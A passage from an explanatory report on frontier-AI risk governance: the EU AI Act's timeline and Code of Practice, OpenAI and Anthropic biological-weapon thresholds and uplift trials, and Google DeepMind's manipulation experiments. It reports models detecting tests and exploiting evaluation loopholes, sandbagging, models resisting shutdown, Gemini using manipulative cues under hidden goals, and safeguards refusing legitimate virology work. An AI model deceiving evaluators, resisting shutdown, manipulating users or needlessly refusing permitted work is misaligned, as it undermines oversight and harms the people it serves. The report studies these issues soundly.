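4. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable.** The developer compares the result with criteria that it set in advance, including levels of capability that trigger stronger safeguards, and leaves a margin for error. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards or hold back the model, then assess it again.

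Scenarios turn a broad risk into something close to a theory of harm, with an attacker, a victim and a series of testable steps. The last stage, deciding whether the risk is acceptable, depends more on judgement. The Code requires companies to have criteria for acceptable risk but largely lets them choose the criteria, subject to the AI Office's supervision. This partly answers Howell's complaint that developers judge risk management by their own objectives, since outsiders can see the criteria and object to them.

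The four named risks differ in how much they leave for a scenario to specify.

| Named risk | What the Code describes | What a scenario must add |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The model makes an attack or accident much easier to cause, or more damaging | Which attackers, and what they could do without the model |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model | What the model then does, and to whom |
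| Cyber offence | The model makes large, sophisticated attacks easier or more damaging | Which targets, and how far the model also helps defenders |
| Harmful manipulation | The model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers | What people would otherwise have believed or done |

The entries on weapons and cyber offence cover making attacks easier, so they imply a baseline of how hard an attack would be without the model. Loss of control is a hazard rather than a harm, since a model that nobody can shut down hurts people only if it then does something harmful. Manipulation is the hardest to test because advertising and political campaigns also try to change beliefs, and the Code does not draw a precise line between persuasion and distortion.

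The Code also requires companies to assign responsibility for risks internally through four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies this requirement as the part of the Code's commitment on responsibility that most needs clarification. In the hospital scenario, one manager might own the cyber risk while a separate team checks that manager's assessment.

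According to the European Parliament's briefing, only harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU has officially recognised, create a presumption that a company following them complies with the Act. Following the Code does not create this presumption. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models.

### What applies in December 2026

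The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current dates, except the date for older models, which comes from the Commission's answers to common questions.

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, and enforcement of the rules on models |
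| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for the high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The Digital Omnibus delayed the last two dates. The Annex III requirements, which had been due in August 2026, were delayed by 16 months. Parliament adopted its position on June 16, and the Council approved the amendments on June 29. They took effect on July 27, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Lawmakers blamed the delay on late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments. The standards bodies have missed two deadlines, and by October 2026 the EU had published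 only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real. She argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. People who want stronger protection can object for a different reason, which is that employment agencies can already rank applicants with AI, but until December 2027 a rejected applicant cannot rely on the Act's high-risk requirements, only on older laws against discrimination and misuse of personal data.

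The rules on models became enforceable on August 2, 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. The AI Office can fine a model's provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the amendments published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the office also supervises systems that a company builds on its own model or on one from the same corporate group, with some exceptions. It would therefore normally supervise the developer's chatbot, and national authorities would supervise the language app and the ranking tool. A national authority that receives a complaint about the ranking tool may need evidence from the AI Office to find out whether the fault lies in the model.

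### Howell's argument

In her AEI post, which predates the Code, Howell argued that risk management fails at its first step for large language models because nobody can define all their harms beforehand. Other people use and modify the models in countless applications, and even the developers cannot explain why a model produces a particular output. She concluded that companies will at best manage the risks they have already encountered, such as biased or inaccurate answers.

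Her longer report contrasts these models with older software, which engineers built from explicit rules to do one thing with increasing precision. Generative models can produce endlessly varied outputs, and they are used in social systems that people also understand poorly. She therefore prefers rules for specific uses, backed by compensation or insurance.

Howell is right that no developer can list every harm, and the Act does not require it. The negative effects in its definition of systemic risk are actual or reasonably foreseeable ones. But companies can manage more than the harms they have already encountered. A developer can describe how people might lose control of a model before that has ever happened. Howell herself writes in the same post that the Act covers "already known or anticipatable" harms, a larger group that still excludes harms nobody anticipates.

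Her preference for specific rules is also less of an alternative than it seems, because Annex III already consists of such rules. These rules protect the rejected applicant better than the patient with the chatbot, because no business is behind the patient's use that has to meet the duties.

Insurance would help most with harms that are frequent, independent and easy to trace. Suppose 1,000 agencies use unrelated ranking tools, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of a €500,000 discrimination claim. An insurer can expect about ten claims a year, costing €5 million in total, and could cover them by charging each agency €5,000 a year. If all the tools run on one model and a single fault affects every agency at once, the average annual cost could still be €5 million, but the insurer would pay nothing in most years and €500 million about once a century. General-purpose models make such shared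 faults more likely, so they weaken insurance as well as risk management.

### Limiting the worst harms without listing them all

A developer can limit the most serious misuses of a model without foreseeing every one. Many attacks on hospitals, for example, would require the same capability, such as finding an unknown flaw in well-defended software. If tests show that a model cannot do this, the developer has limited all of those attacks, including ones it has not imagined. If the model can do it, the developer can restrict access to that capability.

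This reply is strong for harms that depend on a difficult step, but weaker for harms that require little skill, such as bad medical advice, because there is no rare capability to restrict. It also depends on tests that reveal what a model can do. The International AI Safety Report found that models were increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

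The same report found uneven evidence for the Code's four risks. It described criminals and state-linked groups already using AI in cyberattacks. On weapons, several developers had added safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, but it was hard to judge how much practical obstacles would still hinder an attacker. Experiments showed that AI-written text could change people's beliefs about as well as human writing, but documented real-world manipulation was not yet widespread. Experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was. A developer can therefore support its cyber scenarios with records of real attacks, but needs to rely more on experiments and judgement for the other risks.

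### Following a risk through each use

Risk depends on more than the model. A wrong dose in a chatbot's answer is a hazard, but whether it injures someone also depends on how many people see it, how ill they are, and whether a pharmacist catches the mistake. A rule can address the hazard or any of these other factors. For the diagnostic software, the developer could disclose known errors, the software company could test it on patient records, and the clinic could require a doctor to confirm each diagnosis.

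A doctor's check can catch errors that no developer anticipated, so this approach does not require anyone to predict everything the model might do. But it depends on having someone responsible at each point, and a patient using a chatbot at home has no clinic or doctor between them and the model.

The new ban on sexual deepfakes can cover a general-purpose system, such as an image generator, whatever its stated purpose. It applies if the provider intends the system to produce such material, or if this output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The rule works because the harm is easy to recognise. The victim is the person depicted, and the baseline is that nobody makes such an image without that person's consent. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for dangerous medical answers only if they could describe those answers as clearly, which is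 difficult when the right advice depends on the patient.

### Finding harms after release

Monitoring can reveal a harm that nobody foresaw. Howell writes that unknown risks cannot be "even detected ex post", but a harm that was unknown before release can still produce complaints, injuries or unusual patterns in the records. The Code requires developers to monitor their models after release and to report serious incidents.

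Rare failures are easier to find after release, when there are many more conversations to check. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in one of every 100,000 conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 10 percent chance of finding one. If people hold ten million conversations a day after release, about 100 of them will contain a dangerous answer on the first day. A random sample of 300,000 conversations would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

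The reviewers would still have to recognise the answer as dangerous, which may require knowing something the patient never mentioned, such as an allergy. The developer has the conversation, but the hospital that treats the injury may never learn that a chatbot was involved. Privacy rules can make it difficult to link the conversation to the injury. By the time someone does, other patients will have received similar answers. That delay may be tolerable for a mistake that a doctor can correct, but not for an attack that kills thousands of people.

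## Help with biological weapons: a harm defined before it happens

No one is known to have carried out a biological attack with help from an AI system. If developers waited for such an attack before adding safeguards, thousands of people might die first. They therefore try to define the harm in advance with a threat model, which describes who could cause what harm, with what capability, and how. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the best-known example, OpenAI uses threat models to decide what to test and when a model needs safeguards. It accepts that new kinds of risk may require significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred, whereas Howell expected companies to manage only the risks they had already encountered.

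### Five criteria for tracking a risk

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. Tracking means testing each new frontier model for the capability and preparing safeguards for when a model reaches a set level. In the 2025 framework, the company tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself.

A risk is plausible if someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to a severe harm. This excludes a general fear that AI will destabilise society, unless somebody can say how. OpenAI does not yet track a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, because it considers its threat models for that risk too immature.

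A risk counts as measurable only if tests of capability closely track the potential for harm. The risk from nuclear weapons is hard to measure because much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so nobody can fully study it outside a classified setting. OpenAI has moved nuclear weapons to a second list of "Research Categories", for which it develops threat models and tests but sets no thresholds. This is an uncomfortable result because being hard to test for does not make a harm less likely.

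OpenAI calls a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Fake reviews fall far short of this. The hospital software that predicted cost instead of need might count as severe if losing access to extra care shortened enough lives. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it did not fit the criteria.

The fourth criterion is that the outcome is "net new", meaning that people could not have caused it with the tools available in 2021. A model that repeats what a library book already explains adds nothing new. States built biological weapons in the twentieth century, but an attack by a novice can still be net new because the criterion also covers who causes the outcome, at what scale and at what cost.

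Lastly, the harm must be instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel it at once or that nobody has a feasible way to stop it after it begins. The harm from the hospital software doesn't meet this criterion, because researchers found the fault after years of use and then corrected most of it. An epidemic would not allow that much time. The criterion is weaker for harms that build up slowly and that people could correct but don't, because a developer can rely on later correction only if someone makes it.

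### From a threat model to a safeguard

OpenAI turns its biological threat model into two thresholds, called High and Critical.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | An expert, or a model that runs laboratory equipment without people |
| What the model adds | Meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | A highly dangerous new threat, or the whole process of making a regulated or new one |
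| Baseline | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | None stated |
| Feared outcome | More likely and more frequent attacks by non-state groups | Possibly millions of deaths, with few defences |
| Response | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release | No further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |

Both thresholds describe what a model can do, so OpenAI can apply them without predicting an attack. A competition authority can likewise act on a theory of harm without predicting a particular price rise.

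The company starts with automated tests and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. It runs them on a version of the model that rarely refuses, to find out what an attacker who got around the refusals could obtain. It sends the results to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for slower and more expensive evidence such as a laboratory study. If the group concludes that a model has crossed a threshold, staff list the ways in which the planned release could lead to the harm and match each one with safeguards. For example, the model can refuse dangerous requests, and the company can monitor users or give access only to people it trusts.

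Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, combines refusals with trusted access. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model released under two names. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

These safeguards also block honest users. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on the model by about 85 percent to reduce false positives. Anthropic continued to bar virology, toxicology and other work that could serve both medicine and weapons. A biologist who studies viruses for a vaccine may still get no answer from Fable, so that lost help counts against the safeguards in Howell's test.

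### How many deaths make a harm severe?

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with a much lower threshold. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. The company wrote it to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice. The older framework remains in force as OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks, and the company says the two may define catastrophe differently.

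An attack that killed 200 people would be severe under the new definition but not the old one. In other cases the new definition is narrower. The old one does not require a single incident, and it also counts grave injuries, so an attack that killed 40 people and gravely injured 5,000 would meet it but fall short of the new figure for deaths. The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States, would reach neither figure for deaths.

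The lower bar does not make the biological thresholds stricter, because the second and third of the new framework's three tiers repeat the 2025 wording for High and Critical almost exactly. A model that helps a novice create a known threat reaches the same tier whether the likely attack would kill 60 people or 6,000.

### Why the baseline matters

OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, before chatbots based on large language models were widely available. A fixed baseline like this keeps a series of small increases from hiding a large one. Suppose that 10 out of every 1,000 novices who tried to make a weapon would succeed with the 2021 tools, and that each new generation of models adds another 10. With the fifth generation, 60 would succeed. That is six times as many as in 2021, but only a fifth more than with the fourth generation, an increase a company might dismiss as minor.

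But a comparison with 2021 does not show how much one more release would add to the risk. If a rival already offers an equally capable model without safeguards, an attacker whom OpenAI turns away can use the rival's model. OpenAI therefore allows itself to relax its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released such a model without comparable protection. It must also judge that relaxing them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer.

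This exception is reasonable for a single company, since a safeguard that attackers can easily avoid does little good. It is less reassuring for the public, because the least careful developer then influences how much protection the others provide. Both baselines are useful, but for different decisions. Comparison with the tools of 2021 shows how much AI as a whole has changed what a novice can do, while comparison with today's market shows what one company can still prevent.

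### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other tools available. Researchers can measure it by asking people to do harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills to building a weapon, since asking them to build one would be unethical. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025.

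The study randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous answers turned off. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI and then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone in an equipped laboratory, without protocols or technical help from staff. The people who assessed their results did not know who had used AI.

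Together, the five tasks resembled the process of producing a virus from its known genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial is not known to cause disease. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed all three.

So few people finished that the result is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Before the trial, the researchers planned for success rates of 40.4 percent with AI and 18.8 percent without. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

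The other results are somewhat more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference became significant when the researchers counted only people who attended at least 35 sessions, but that analysis leaves out those who gave up. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

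After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62. Under the model's assumptions, there is about an 86 percent chance that AI helps at all. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make success ten times as likely, but only weak evidence that they had no effect.

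The study could overstate or understate how much AI would help a real attacker. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, and AI might help more or less with those steps. They also had little practice using the models and could not work on the tasks outside the sessions, while a determined person might spend years on the work or find collaborators.

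### Better answers on a computer

A study of computer-based tasks gave a very different impression of similar models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult questions and programming tasks related to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Biology experts without AI had also answered four of the question sets, and novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them.

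Both studies used models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so better models cannot explain most of the gap. The difference in tasks probably explains more, because a novice can copy a correct answer from a chatbot but has to keep cells alive by hand. Participants in the laboratory trial, whether or not they had access to AI, rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The two figures are not directly comparable, though, because one measures correct answers and the other measures completed laboratory work.

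Users also did not get the best performance the models could give. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the models often scored higher alone than when a novice used them. Uplift could therefore increase as people become more skilled with AI, or as AI systems need less guidance, even if the models' knowledge does not improve.

### What the models of 2026 can do

Developers have released several generations of models since these studies, and Anthropic now treats its strongest models as dangerous enough to require safeguards. Its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two thresholds it uses, which are similar to OpenAI's. A model at the first, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at the second, CB-2, could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

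Anthropic judged in September 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 had CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable 5.

Anthropic has become less certain of its judgements about CB-2. For Mythos 5, released earlier in 2026, it called the decision "much less clear" than for previous models. It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if there were no safeguards, but still judged it to be below the threshold.

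Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, also stayed below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's results from an exercise in which teams used the model on research problems about rare earths and about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often exaggerated how new an idea was.

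Anthropic's exercise studied expert-level research rather than novices' practical work, so it does not update the laboratory trial's findings or show how many novices would succeed with today's models. The 15-day figure is also the graders' estimate, whereas Hong and colleagues measured how people performed without AI. The trial, however, cannot show that today's models are safe for novices to use without safeguards.

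Some evidence now also comes from outside research settings. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers attempted misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Ortutay's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports that in one case the company blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed Anthropic's report before publication, called its findings "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using AI, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

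These cases make the threat model more plausible, but they don't measure uplift. Scientists also propose this kind of research for civilian purposes, and no one can tell from a blocked request what the person would have achieved with an answer. The cases do suggest that developers should pay attention to sophisticated users as well as novices. Anthropic says it aimed the safeguards on its 2025 models mainly at novices because those models, unlike its current ones, were far from being able to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research.

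### From a test score to the probability of an attack

To get from a model's test score to the probability of an attack, a developer has to make a series of inferences.

1. **From the score to the model's ability.** A better prompt or additional tools may reveal abilities that the test missed. A model may also underperform deliberately, which OpenAI calls "sandbagging".
2. **From the model's ability to the user's.** Zhang and colleagues found that novices often got less from a model than it could do alone.
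3. **From answers to laboratory work.** Someone who knows what to do may still lack the practical skill to do it.
4. **From separate tasks to a whole project.** An attacker has to obtain materials and equipment, complete every stage and avoid discovery.
5. **From volunteers to attackers.** An attacker may be more determined than a paid student, or have more money and expert help.
6. **From tests without safeguards to normal use.** Filters and monitoring should stop some attackers. In the computer study, though, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.
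7. **From ability to attempts.** No test of a model shows how many people want to carry out such an attack.
8. **From a weapon to deaths.** The toll depends on what the attacker releases, how people respond and what medical care is available.

The seventh inference is the hardest part of the calculation. If *n* people a year attempt an attack and each has an independent chance *s* of success, the probability of at least one successful attack is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*, which is close to *n* × *s* when that product is small. If 20 people try each year, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of success without AI, the annual probability is about 0.2 percent. If AI makes each attempt 1.42 times as likely to succeed, it rises to about 0.28 percent. But if the number of attempts could be anything from 2 to 200, the probability with AI ranges from about 0.03 to 2.8 percent. AI might also encourage more people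 to try, which a trial of volunteers cannot detect.

The possible outcome is clear but its probability is not, which is close to Knightian uncertainty. OpenAI says it estimates both the probability and the severity of harm from biological risks, but the tiers in its framework describe capabilities and give no probabilities. A laboratory trial makes one part of the problem measurable by creating the group of comparable cases that Knight thought people needed to calculate a probability, but the number of attackers remains a guess.

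A developer can still calculate how probable a harm must be to justify the cost of a safeguard. Under the stricter version of Howell's cost test, a safeguard is worth having if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year, including lost research, and prevents half of the harm. It would be worth having against a $200 billion catastrophe if the annual probability were above 0.1 percent, and against a $1 billion incident if the annual probability were above 20 percent. People who disagree about the exact probability of the catastrophe may still agree that it is above 0.1 percent.

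### Do the tests track the harm?

Developers measure a proxy, such as correct answers about virology, because they cannot measure attacks. Critics have good reason to distrust that proxy, because models that did very well on biology tests produced no clear improvement in the laboratory trial's main outcome. A high score may therefore exaggerate the danger. A low score can also be wrong if testers failed to draw out what the model could do.

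OpenAI replies that the automated tests are only a first check. A poor result can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a good result does not prove that it has. The company treats each measurement as a lower bound on what people may later get from the model. It has sometimes applied safeguards because it could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold.

This is a sound way to use an imperfect test, as long as models still fail it. Once they pass every easy test, there are no poor results to provide reassurance, and the decision depends on expert judgement and slow exercises with human participants. An outside group, MCNAIR, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and noted how much Anthropic's CB-2 decision relied on such exercises. The newest automated test for that threshold that MCNAIR knew of dated from May 2026.

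Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross CB-2, but asks what result would have counted as crossing it. He also doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance. Anthropic could answer his question by announcing before each exercise which feasibility score would lead it to treat a model as CB-2. That would make its theory of harm easier to test, because outsiders would know which result counted against the company's conclusion. It would not help catch sudden jumps, since an exercise can only measure the abilities its designers thought to include.

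### Who sets the thresholds?

Critics also object that the companies choose their own thresholds and decide whether their products have crossed them. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that company leaders can reject, although a committee of the board oversees their decisions. A company under commercial pressure could raise a threshold just as a model approaches it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the company's recent policy changes.

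Changing a threshold is not by itself evidence of bad faith. A company that learns more about how experts use its models should revise a threshold it wrote with novices in mind. Companies also know more than regulators about their unreleased models, and someone has to set a threshold before the law does. The law now provides a partial check, since OpenAI could not carry the higher severity figure from its own framework into the one the law requires. But the legal definition covers the size of the harm and leaves the company to decide how much help to a novice is "meaningful".

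Outside reviewers can challenge a company's conclusions about risk. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that AI automating research and development posed a very low risk of catastrophe, and found that the company had not adequately supported this claim. METR could examine the argument closely because Anthropic had given it unpublished material. A similar review of biological risk would depend on a company choosing to share such material, unless the law required it to.

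Reviewers also need to check that the safeguards are running. Anthropic first released models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 it did not run those filters on its contractors' conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company disclosed the gap itself. Outsiders who had read only its thresholds could not have found it.

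## Manipulation by chatbots: a harm that changes with the setting

A chatbot that talks someone into a bad decision may have manipulated them, or given honest reasons for something that turned out badly. These cases are hard to tell apart, and AI developers disagree about whether manipulation is defined clearly enough to test for before they release a model.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, citing its definition of severe harm but not explaining how persuasion fell short of it. If chatbots swung an election, the consequences could be very serious, though hard to trace to particular conversations. The company said it would handle persuasion in other ways. It prohibits the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and it investigates influence operations, which are covert, organised attempts to sway public opinion.

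Three months later, the EU's Code of Practice named harmful manipulation as one of its four risks, so OpenAI's May 2026 framework covers it. But OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no tiers for manipulation, though it does for the other three risks. It expects monitoring after release to work better than testing models beforehand.

Google DeepMind chose to test for manipulation, and in September 2025 added it to the capabilities for which it sets a warning threshold (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably result. The announcement does not specify how large a change must be to count as substantial.

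### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Google DeepMind researchers described their test in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, March 2026). They define persuasion as any influence meant to change what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion relies on facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. The persuader is open about the goal, and the other person is free to weigh the case and reject it. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is a kind of manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief.

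Suppose a chatbot is trying to get a customer to leave an investment fund. If it points out that the fund charges 2 percent a year, it is using rational persuasion. If it makes her feel guilty about gambling with her children's future, it is manipulating her. If it invents a fee, it is deceiving her. She might make the same choice in all three conversations.

### Process harm and outcome harm

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm occurs whenever a manipulator tries to get around a person's reasoning, even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does in a way that is against their interests.

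Process harm and outcome harm can each occur without the other. A chatbot that frightens a smoker into quitting with exaggerated statistics causes process harm but leaves him healthier. An investor who loses money after hearing honest reasons to buy a fund is worse off, but nobody has manipulated her. The baseline for process harm is a conversation in which the chatbot argued honestly. The baseline for outcome harm is what the person would otherwise have believed or done, which nobody can observe.

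The definition varies even within Google DeepMind. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), a post announcing the research, describes harmful manipulation as tricking people into harmful choices. The frightened smoker has been harmfully manipulated under the research paper's definition but not under the post's.

According to Akbulut and colleagues, Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities only if those practices cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that exploits a user's loneliness to sell him a useless $20 supplement has probably not caused significant harm. If it does the same to a million people, they lose $20 million in total, and a regulator would have to argue that many small losses add up to significant harm.

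The requirement keeps the ban from covering every pushy sales pitch. But a developer testing a model before release can observe only how the model behaves, not what will happen to its users. Akbulut and colleagues give this as one reason to measure process harm as well. Their other reason, which their experiments tested, is that manipulative behaviour might predict harmful outcomes and so give developers an early warning.

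### Nine studies with 10,101 people

The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. In each country they ran one study on public policy, one on finance and one on health. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and then gave their opinion again. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three ways of learning more:

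- **Explicit steering.** Participants chatted with the model, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
- **Non-explicit steering.** The model had the same kind of hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate. The researchers told it not to invent information or deceive anyone.
- **Control.** Participants turned over cards with arguments for one side and did not use AI.

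In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a riskier one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a real bonus of about a dollar on their strategy. In the health studies, they compared two invented supplements and could give up part of their bonus for a trial supply. In the policy studies, they could agree to sign a petition or donate to an organisation that, unknown to them, did not exist.

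The results are odds ratios. Among finance participants who began on the opposite side from the model's goal, 327 (65 percent) switched sides under explicit steering and 175 did not, so the odds of switching were 327/175, or 1.87. With the cards, 153 (35 percent) switched and 282 did not, for odds of 0.54. Dividing 1.87 by 0.54 gives an odds ratio of about 3.4. A ratio of 1 would mean the chatbot did no better than the cards.

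| Outcome | Steering | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides | Explicit | 2.10* | 3.44* | 1.42* |
| Switched sides | Non-explicit | 1.83* | 3.05* | 0.79 |
| Held the same view much more strongly | Explicit | 1.46* | 4.76* | 1.04 |
| Held the same view much more strongly | Non-explicit | 1.39* | 3.53* | 0.73* |
| Agreed to sign a petition or see an adviser | Explicit | 1.34* | 1.20 | 1.07 |
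| Agreed to sign a petition or see an adviser | Non-explicit | 1.25* | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Gave up or staked money | Explicit | 1.25 | 1.52* | 1.16 |
| Gave up or staked money | Non-explicit | 1.25 | 1.38* | 1.02 |

*An asterisk marks a ratio whose 95 percent confidence interval excludes 1.*

The chatbot changed beliefs more than behaviour. In the policy studies, 40 percent of people under explicit steering agreed to sign a petition, compared with 34 percent of those who read the cards. In the finance studies, 62 percent staked their bonus, compared with 52 percent. The chatbot had no clear effect on behaviour in the health studies, and without instructions to manipulate, it was worse than the cards at strengthening people's preferences.

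### Why one setting does not predict another

A company that tested Gemini only on health questions might have concluded that it was a weak persuader, while a test on investments would have given the opposite impression. Akbulut and colleagues therefore recommend testing a model in each high-risk setting where people are likely to use it. This is hard to do for a general-purpose model, because its developer does not know all those settings.

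Some of the difference between settings may come from the baseline cards. The health cards contained reviews supposedly written by members of a focus group, and they changed more minds than the cards in the other studies. Participants also found the health chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable, perhaps because its built-in safety rules made it cautious. The low health ratios could therefore reflect persuasive cards, a weaker chatbot or users who are harder to sway about their health, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

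Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. They were more likely to commit to an action in the health and policy studies, although fewer of them came to hold their view more strongly. These comparisons combine the experimental conditions, so they do not show that the model manipulates Indians more successfully. People in one country may be more willing to sign petitions, whatever they have just read. The policies and the investment funds also differed between countries. The results are still a good reason not to rely only on tests from the UK and the US.

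### More manipulation without more success

To measure process harm, the researchers checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, or "cues", including appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency, pressure to conform, and blaming or disparaging an outside group. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 percent of the model's replies under explicit steering and in 8.8 percent under non-explicit steering, when nobody had told the model to use such tactics.

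Explicit steering did not change many more minds about policy, although it should have if these tactics worked. The differences between the two kinds of steering were not statistically significant there. Explicit steering had an advantage on some measures in finance and health, but nobody counted the cues in those conversations. Fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while disparaging outside groups and casting doubt on sources such as the news media were associated with more. No cue was significantly associated with behaviour.

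These are only correlations. A model might use guilt mostly when a user is already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is. The count is also imprecise, because another language model did the counting. It was right about 95 percent of the time on clear examples but only 57 percent on a set chosen to include difficult ones.

Still, the results weaken the case for using cues as an early warning. A developer that halved the number of manipulative replies would reduce process harm but could not assume the model had become less persuasive.

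### What the measures miss

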